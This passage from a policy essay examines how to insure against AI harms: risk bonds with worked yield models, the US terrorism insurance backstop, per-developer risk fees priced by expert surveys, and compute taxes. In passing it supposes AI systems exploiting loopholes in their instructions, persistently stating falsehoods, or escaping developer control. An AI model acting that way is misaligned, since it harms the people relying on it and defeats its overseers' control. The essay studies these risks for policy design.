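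Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, set aside the debate over extreme disasters and design a bond for current systems. The bond would cover "rogue" behavior, in which a system departs from its stated goals or safety policies in a way that causes harm or seriously misleads people. For example, a system might exploit a loophole in its instructions or keep stating falsehoods where accuracy matters. Each developer would define its own payment trigger, and victims would receive money directly from escrow.

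They use a simple model to show how the yield would respond to a system's safety. A system's impact is a single number, positive if it does good and negative if it does harm. Investors think this number follows a bell-shaped curve (a logistic distribution) with average μ and width s. A small s means the system is predictable. If the impact falls to a trigger level τ or below, investors lose all their money. The chance of that is

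p = 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Investors buy the bond only if they like it at least as much as a safe asset. Suppose the safe asset returns r for each dollar invested and a measures how much investors dislike risk. Competition then sets the bond's promised return, R, at

R = −(1/a) × ln(1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − p))

The table uses invented scores, a safe return of 4% and a risk aversion of 1.

| | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Yield above the safe rate |
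|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | −30 | 1.8% | 3.4 points |
| Safer system | 15 | 10 | −30 | 1.1% | 2.1 points |
| More predictable system | 10 | 8 | −30 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| Trigger that is harder to reach | 10 | 10 | −50 | 0.2% | 0.5 points |

In the middle rows, a developer pays less if it makes its system safer or helps investors understand it better, which is the result Papyshev and colleagues want. The effect of disclosure is less certain than in their model, because they assume that new information makes investors more confident without changing the average they expect. Information about a dangerous system could easily lower that average and raise the yield.

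The last row shows a bigger problem, because the developer pays the lowest yield by choosing a trigger that almost never pays out, without making anything safer. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to punish developers for triggers that are too narrow or too vague. Investors might well charge more for a vague trigger, but in this model a narrow one protects their money, so they would accept a lower yield. A regulator would need to set a minimum standard for triggers to protect victims.

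The source of μ and s is also unclear. Independent auditors would rate both, but Papyshev and colleagues concede that auditors cannot predict unpredictable behavior and can only certify that a developer manages its risks well. A certificate does not give investors a value for μ or s. Their safeguards for auditors are better developed than those for the safety index. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation, auditors could not sell advice to developers they audit, and other experts would review some of the reports.

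Catastrophe bonds are a poor match for everyday AI failures. In one of the paper's examples, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay a man about $4,000 because its Gemini model had wrongly described him as the owner of a betting site. Ordinary insurance can handle claims of that size without locking up the full amount of cover in advance. Leung and colleagues found that ordinary insurance can handle claims over chatbots' false statements generally.

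Papyshev and colleagues ask why a developer would not set aside its own money, and answer that a bond guarantees payment when an insurer might be insolvent. An escrow account funded by the developer would do the same and might cost less. If five developers together put $500 million in escrow, with a capital cost of 5% a year and an expected loss of 2%, they would pay $25 million for capital and $10 million for losses, or $35 million in total. Bond investors would charge $50 million or more. The extra cost of at least $15 million would buy some outside scrutiny and protection from a sudden $500 million loss, which a young company might value.

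### What a bond price would reveal

Reti and Weil hope that AI bonds would also help reinsurers and others discover the price of extreme AI risk. Regulators could use such a price, since break-even analysis, Jones's model and Weil's punitive damages all need a probability that nobody knows. But a bond's spread doesn't directly give that probability, because the spread is a multiple of the expected loss and the multiple varies. A 12% spread on an AI bond would imply an expected loss of 1.1% at the multiple Beazley paid in 2024 (10.7) and 5.2% at the market average of mid-2026 (2.3). The spread could also fall by half because investors had more money to spend, even if the danger hadn't changed.

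Investors also know far less about the risk than developers do. Suppose half of all developers have a 1% chance of a payout each year and the other half have a 3% chance, but investors can't tell which are which. At a multiple of 6, they charge everyone 12%. The safer developers would pay only 6% if investors could identify them, so they have a reason not to buy coverage. If they all stay out, the price for the rest rises to 18%. A license condition would keep the safer developers in the market. A good index would let investors tell the two groups apart, but then most of the information would come from the index rather than the price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar objection to the January article. It argues that somebody must still do the costly work of assessing the risk before a bond can be sold, so bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Weil co-wrote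 it, though he may not agree with this part.

#### Hedging against a crash

An AI disaster would probably lower share prices at the same time as it caused losses for bondholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Reti and Weil recognize the problem and suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares.

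Suppose a fund puts $100 million into an AI bond with a 12% spread, and a disaster that wiped out the bond would cut AI companies' share prices by 40%. To recover its $100 million, the fund would have to bet against $250 million of those shares. If the shares normally return five percentage points a year more than safe assets, the bet would cost $12.5 million in an average year, slightly more than the $12 million spread. The fund could instead hedge only part of the risk, or buy options that pay after a crash, but the options' sellers would charge for the same danger. Investors would want a higher spread to pay for hedging, which would make the bond's price even harder to interpret.

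#### Disasters too large for the bond

Even a perfect bond price would measure only how likely a disaster is to reach the trigger. Like the premium on an insurance policy with a payout limit, it would give no information about the larger losses that concerned Weitzman.

The price of AI bonds gives no information about the risk of human extinction. If everyone died, Treasury bills would be as worthless as AI bonds, so the risk gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other. Another reader of AI Frontiers objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, no means of measurement and no industry. Reti and Weil argue that cheaper cover for safer developers would reduce the risk of extinction too. That could be true if the same precautions prevent both extinction and smaller disasters, but the incentive would not help anyone estimate the risk.

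#### If nobody buys

Reti and Weil argue that a failed sale would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. A sale could also fail because investors distrust the trigger, fear a stock market crash, or have funds that are not set up to hold such a bond. The fund manager Luca Albertini raised the fund structure problem for AI, cyber and data center risks in September, as Willard reported in *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures* (2026).

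In the model in *AI Risk Bonds*, investors refuse the bond at any yield once the chance of a payout reaches e^(−ar), where a is their risk aversion and r is the gross safe return. With a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), that limit is 35% if risk aversion is 1 but 4.4% if it is 3. An observer who did not know investors' risk aversion therefore could not tell from a failed sale whether the developer was very dangerous or moderately dangerous. If the law also required bonds for a license, a failed sale would shut the developer down regardless of why the sale failed.

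Comparing developers would be more useful. Suppose two developers sold bonds on the same day with the same trigger and length, and one had to pay 15% while the other paid 10%. General nervousness about AI would affect both rates, so the gap would be decent evidence that investors thought the first developer was more dangerous. This works only if each bond covers disasters caused by its own developer, rather than by any developer in the industry.

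Regulators could also ask insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical AI disaster. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, doubt that bond markets can price AI catastrophes without data on past losses. They propose copying a yearly exercise in which the US Treasury describes a terrorist attack and most commercial insurers have to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centers in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. Such an exercise estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. That is still more information than a bond price could provide about disasters larger than any bond would cover.

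### What investors have bought so far

In May 2026 Leung and colleagues wrote that AI catastrophe bonds did not yet exist because there was no accepted trigger for payouts. They compared six ways to cover the failure of a widely used model and expected bonds to appear fifth, after mutuals and reinsurance pools but before a government backstop. These bonds would protect insurers and might pay when a model provider suffers a long outage or has to withdraw a model. An outage is easy to measure, but bonds with these triggers might not pay if a model stayed online while giving thousands of hospitals slightly wrong advice for a month.

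Investors' interest in AI has so far centered on buildings and chips rather than on harm caused by a model's behavior. In November the underwriter Arbol launched insurance on the resale value of the processors that run AI models, as Willard reported in *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk* (2026). Around the same time, the rating agency AM Best held a webinar on the concentration of property risk in data centers, according to Willard's *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (2026).

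Investors are only beginning to accept other disasters that people cause on purpose. In July Artemis reported the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States, a $67.5 million deal for the insurer AXA XL that also covers storms. The closest existing bond to an AI bond is probably Cumulus Re, which pays after a long cloud outage. Hannover Re renewed it in 2026, according to Artemis. An insurer could adapt it fairly easily to cover outages at an AI provider. That would help businesses that depend on a model, but not people harmed by a model that was working.

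## Government as the last insurer

Bonds, mutuals and ordinary policies stop paying at some limit, and victims of a large enough disaster usually turn to the government. The United States has had a formal plan for such losses from terrorism since 2002, and several proposals for AI borrow from it.

### The withdrawal of terrorism cover in 2001

Before September 11, 2001, commercial insurance policies generally covered damage by terrorists. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers repaid about two-thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism.

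Lenders often refuse to finance a large building without terrorism cover, so the exclusions threatened construction. Congress warned in 2002 that the lack of cover could hamper building projects and push up rents. Airlines had a more urgent problem because, within days of the attacks, insurers gave notice that they would cancel most cover for harm to people on the ground from war and terrorism. Governments provided that cover instead.

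*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction and grounded aviation". This overstates the effect on aviation, because the US government had already grounded flights for security reasons and began providing cover at about the time insurers' cancellations took effect. The effect on construction is hard to separate from that year's recession. But the paper's main point is reasonable. It says that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

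### How the federal program works

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires commercial property and liability insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. Customers can refuse it, but about 75% of eligible policies include some. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its support. After an attack, the program works as follows:

- The Treasury secretary consults the attorney general and the homeland security secretary, then decides whether to certify the attack as terrorism.
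- The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million that year.
- Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
- Neither pays for insured losses above a combined $100 billion in a year.
- The Treasury later recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

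Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums loses $3 billion in a terrorist attack. It pays a $1 billion deductible and 20% of the other $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in total, and the government pays the remaining $1.6 billion. If losses across the industry are well below the 2026 threshold of $58.7 billion, the Treasury must recover 140% of what it paid, or $2.24 billion, through a surcharge that also applies to businesses that refused terrorism cover. After larger losses, the Treasury can choose not to recover part of the money.

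The program has never paid a claim, so the best guide to what it might pay is the Treasury's yearly exercise with insurers. In the 2026 scenario, an attack on data centers in Virginia, insurers projected about $14.6 billion in losses, nearly $13 billion from cyber policies. The government would pay $4.8 billion and recover about $6.8 billion.

Companies' own captive insurers would benefit most, because the government would pay 48% of their losses but only about 26% of other insurers' losses. A captive may collect little in premiums, which can make its deductible very small. If Congress copied this rule for AI, a developer's captive could charge its parent $10 million a year for $1 billion of cover. Its deductible would be $2 million, and after a $1 billion loss the government would pay $798 million.

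### Renewal, cyberattacks and AI

The program expires on December 31, 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 and set deadlines for the Treasury's certification decisions (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed a different extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). On December 7, Newsroom America listed a House vote on terrorism insurance for that week, apparently on the Senate's version.

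The House bill does not mention AI, and the Senate bill as introduced only extended the program. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests the smaller step of having the Federal Insurance Office use the program to commission models of AI catastrophes.

The federal terrorism insurance program might already cover some AI disasters. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the program can cover cyberattacks under eligible types of insurance policy. But the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2025 that many cyberattacks might not meet the criteria for certification. According to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the attack might not be violent or dangerous enough, its purpose might be unclear, or the damage might be outside the United States.

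The government's terrorism insurance program probably wouldn't cover losses caused by a model that escaped its developer's control, because the law requires that a person committed the act to coerce the public or the government. An attack by terrorists who used a chatbot to make a virus could meet that condition. However, insurers that exclude biological weapons from the rest of a policy can also exclude them from its terrorism cover, and the program does not pay for uninsured losses.

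### Whether free cover weakens precautions

Economists would expect free government support to make insurers and their customers less careful, but there is little evidence either way. Researchers cannot compare losses at insured and uninsured buildings because there have been no claims. Congress requires the Federal Insurance Office to report on six topics, including the price and availability of insurance, but not on whether insured businesses take fewer precautions.

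The deductible and the 20% share preserve some of the incentive to be careful. In the data center scenario, insurers and their reinsurers would still bear two-thirds of the loss. Insurers collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, not counting captive insurers. Customers therefore pay something for the risk, although the government receives none of the premiums.

Even good evidence from terrorism insurance would have little bearing on AI developers. A developer would be buying cover for harm that its own product does to other people, so moral hazard is a much bigger concern than it is for a building's owner, who is the terrorists' target and has other strong reasons to protect tenants. The Government Accountability Office advised that any separate federal program for cyberterrorism should include security requirements or rewards for better security, and the case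 for such conditions is at least as strong for AI.

### A fee for each developer's risk

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes charging developers in advance for the government's promise to cover them. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover the developer without a private insurer in between. Trout criticizes existing programs for pricing risk crudely. Nuclear plants, for example, paid indemnity fees based only on their maximum power.

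The fee would equal the expected harm:

fee = probability of each disaster × harm it would do, added up

In the earlier example, a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster gives a developer with $50 billion of assets an expected loss of only $5 million. Trout's fee would be $100 million. A $20 million precaution that halved the risk would cut the fee by $50 million, so the developer would pay for it.

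This works even for a disaster the government could never compensate, such as human extinction, because the developer pays before anything happens. Trout also describes the program as a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it imposes on others, and for disasters of that size it is not really insurance. Unlike a private insurer, the government doesn't have to hold $1 trillion in reserve, and taxpayers bear that risk instead.

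Trout leaves unclear whether each developer's fee would reflect its own risk, and the incentive depends on this. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the number of computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms, but he also refers to individualized fees. If five similar developers all pay a fee based on their average risk, a developer that halves its own risk lowers the average by only 10%. Its fee falls by $10 million, so the $20 million precaution is no longer worth buying. To preserve the incentive, the government would have to estimate each developer's risk separately.

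A developer could also become careless after paying. The fee covers a training run, but much of the danger depends on how the developer releases and monitors the model afterward. If the developer weakened its safeguards, it would pay no more until the next fee. Making it bear part of every loss, as the terrorism program does with insurers, would give it a reason to stay careful, but only about losses it could afford.

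Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many supporters. To set each project's funding, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. A developer that secretly split its $4 million among four front companies would get the project the extra $12 million, so the government would need to check who the donors were.

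### The Bayesian Truth Serum

A government agency would estimate the harm from each disaster, and a survey would ask experts to estimate the probabilities. Trout would include developers in the survey, since they know things about their models that outsiders don't. To encourage honest answers, he would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

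Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. A second part of the rule, left out below, rewards accurate predictions.

Imagine that 100 experts examine a new model and must call its risk "high" (1 in 1,000) or "low" (1 in 10,000). They all believe beforehand that either 40 or 20 of them will find signs of danger, and that the two cases are equally likely. An expert who finds such signs now thinks 40 is the likelier number and predicts that 33% will answer "high". One who finds nothing predicts 29%. If everyone is honest, the scores are:

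| Answer | If 40 experts found danger | If 20 experts found danger |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Low | −0.15 | 0.13 |

An expert who found danger puts the chance of the first case at two-thirds, and so expects to score 0.05 by answering "high" and −0.06 by answering "low". An expert who found nothing puts that chance at 43%, and expects to score −0.10 by answering "high" and 0.01 by answering "low". Both do best by telling the truth, and if each point is worth $100,000, lying costs either of them about $11,000 on average.

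The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. It can reward a minority view, unlike a prize for agreeing with the majority.

### From answers to a fee

Trout does not say how to combine the experts' answers, and the method affects the fee. If 40 experts say 1 in 1,000 and 60 say 1 in 10,000, the mean is 4.6 in 10,000, and the fee for a $1 trillion disaster is $460 million. The median is 1 in 10,000, which gives a fee of $100 million. If the experts are equally reliable, the mean is better because expected harm depends on the average probability, but a few extreme answers can change the resulting fee a lot.

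The scores also reward honesty, not accuracy. The method's main advantage is that it can score answers without waiting for a disaster to show who was right, but experts who all make the same mistake will still earn money. The AI experts and superforecasters who disagreed widely in the 2022 tournament may all have been honest, so the official would largely determine the fee by choosing which experts to ask.

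#### Shading and collusion

A developer has far more at stake in the fee than in its score. If one of the 100 respondents changes its answer from "high" to "low", the mean falls enough to cut the fee by $9 million. To outweigh that saving, the government would have to make each point worth about $82 million. If 40 respondents honestly answered "high", each would then earn more than $20 million, while the other 60 would each owe about $12 million.

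Trout mentions raising the payments, but his other idea is better: ignore a developer's answer when setting its own fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by lying, but it can raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating the danger of their models. Trout welcomes this rivalry because it makes a secret agreement among developers less stable, though it doesn't make their answers honest. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts. However, many people who know the newest models work for developers, own shares in them or want them to slow down, so they could have reasons to skew their estimates.

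At ordinary payments, the experts would lose little by colluding. If all 100 agreed to answer "low" and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero. At $100,000 a point, each would give up at most about $5,000 of what they expected to earn by answering honestly, and a developer could easily cover that loss. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

Trout would also bar participants from polling experts just before the survey, because the rule works only if predictions come from a respondent's own knowledge. But the government would repeat the survey about once a year, and the published fees would reveal roughly how people had answered last time. If everyone then predicted the same result and it came true, every answer would score zero, so honesty would earn no reward. Trout cites a 2013 study in support of the method but says it needs more tests. A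 regulator could still use the survey as advice and discount suspicious answers.

#### The fee for mass deaths

The fee becomes enormous when it includes extinction. The table shows the yearly fee for the whole industry, using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $12 million and the tournament's forecasts, spread evenly over the 28 years to 2050.

| Lives counted | Superforecasters' estimate | AI experts' estimate |
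|---|---|---|
| 330 million Americans | $42 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 8 billion people | $1 trillion | $38 trillion |

The largest figure is more than the yearly GDP of the United States. Using the VSL requires less extrapolation here than in Jones's model, because the yearly risk to each person is between about 1 in 93,000 and 1 in 2,500, fairly close to the job risks from which economists estimate the VSL. The calculation still doesn't account for everyone dying together.

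The industry could afford the fees for smaller disasters. For a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster with 10,000 deaths and $60 billion of damage, the fee would be $180 million for the whole industry. The government could charge only for disasters like this one, but that would leave out the extreme risks that led Trout to propose the program. If it charged for extinction in full, the fee could amount to a ban on training large models. A ban might be justified if the experts are right, but legislators should decide that openly and not leave it to a survey average.

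#### Political pressure and foreign developers

Politicians could lower the fee without altering anyone's survey answers, because the agency would choose which disasters to ask about, how much harm to assume each would do, and whose lives to count. Developers would lobby over all three choices, and a government that wanted its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals might readily agree.

Congress has shown little interest in charging for a backstop. In 2026 a House committee considered an amendment that would have cut the government's share of terrorism losses from 80% to 70%, shortened the extension, and required a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The committee rejected it 49 to 2, according to Hermann. Members may have objected to the other changes more than to the study, but a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars would face much stronger opposition than a study.

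A fee on training runs would also encourage developers to train abroad. The United States could instead charge any company that sells Americans access to a large model, wherever it trained the model. That charge would not apply to a foreign developer that gave its weights away. If every country charged for expected deaths among its own people, the fees together would cover the whole risk, but a country could attract developers by charging nothing.

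### A tax on computing power

A simpler policy is to tax the computing operations used in training. Officials can measure these much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster, and they wouldn't need to survey experts every year. The tax would also be harder to manipulate, though legislators would still need some estimate of the danger to set the rate.

The computing tax has the same weakness as Jones's tax on chips. It encourages smaller training runs but not safer ones. Suppose two developers each use enough computing power to owe $100 million, and one has spent $20 million to halve its risk. Both still owe $100 million, although an accurate individual fee for the careful developer would be $50 million. The tax also becomes outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Trout's effective compute is designed to fix this problem,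 but if his fee depended on effective compute alone, it would just be a computing tax with a rate set by survey.

A government could combine the two by taxing computing power and giving a rebate for safeguards that an auditor has checked. A $30 million rebate would persuade the second developer to buy the $20 million precaution. The rebate would work only for safeguards that officials could name and verify, so it would give developers less reason to find new ones. But the survey could easily go wrong, so the tax and rebate are probably still the better policy to start with.

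### Stetler's three tiers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) makes the proposal closest to existing programs. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. Stetler draws on the nuclear and terrorism programs as well as crop, flood and malpractice insurance. He wants insurers to make good safety practices a condition of cover, with eligibility rules that change with the technology.

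In a hypothetical example, private policies might pay the first $300 million of a loss and the pool might pay the rest, up to a total of $10 billion. In a $50 billion disaster, the government would pay $40 billion, or 80%. The private policies and the pool would give insurers and developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but little extra reason to prevent the largest ones unless the government charged for its share or set strict conditions.

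Congress could try to recover the money afterward, as it would after a terrorist attack. At a 140% recovery rate, the bill would be $56 billion. The terrorism surcharge spreads the cost over businesses nationwide, but if only five frontier developers had to pay, they would owe an average of $11.2 billion each, and the one that caused the disaster might already be bankrupt. A surcharge on everyone who buys AI services would be easier to collect, but it would make customers pay for a developer's carelessness. Charging developers in advance according to their risk would avoid this, but the government would need the probabilities that Trout hopes to get from his survey.
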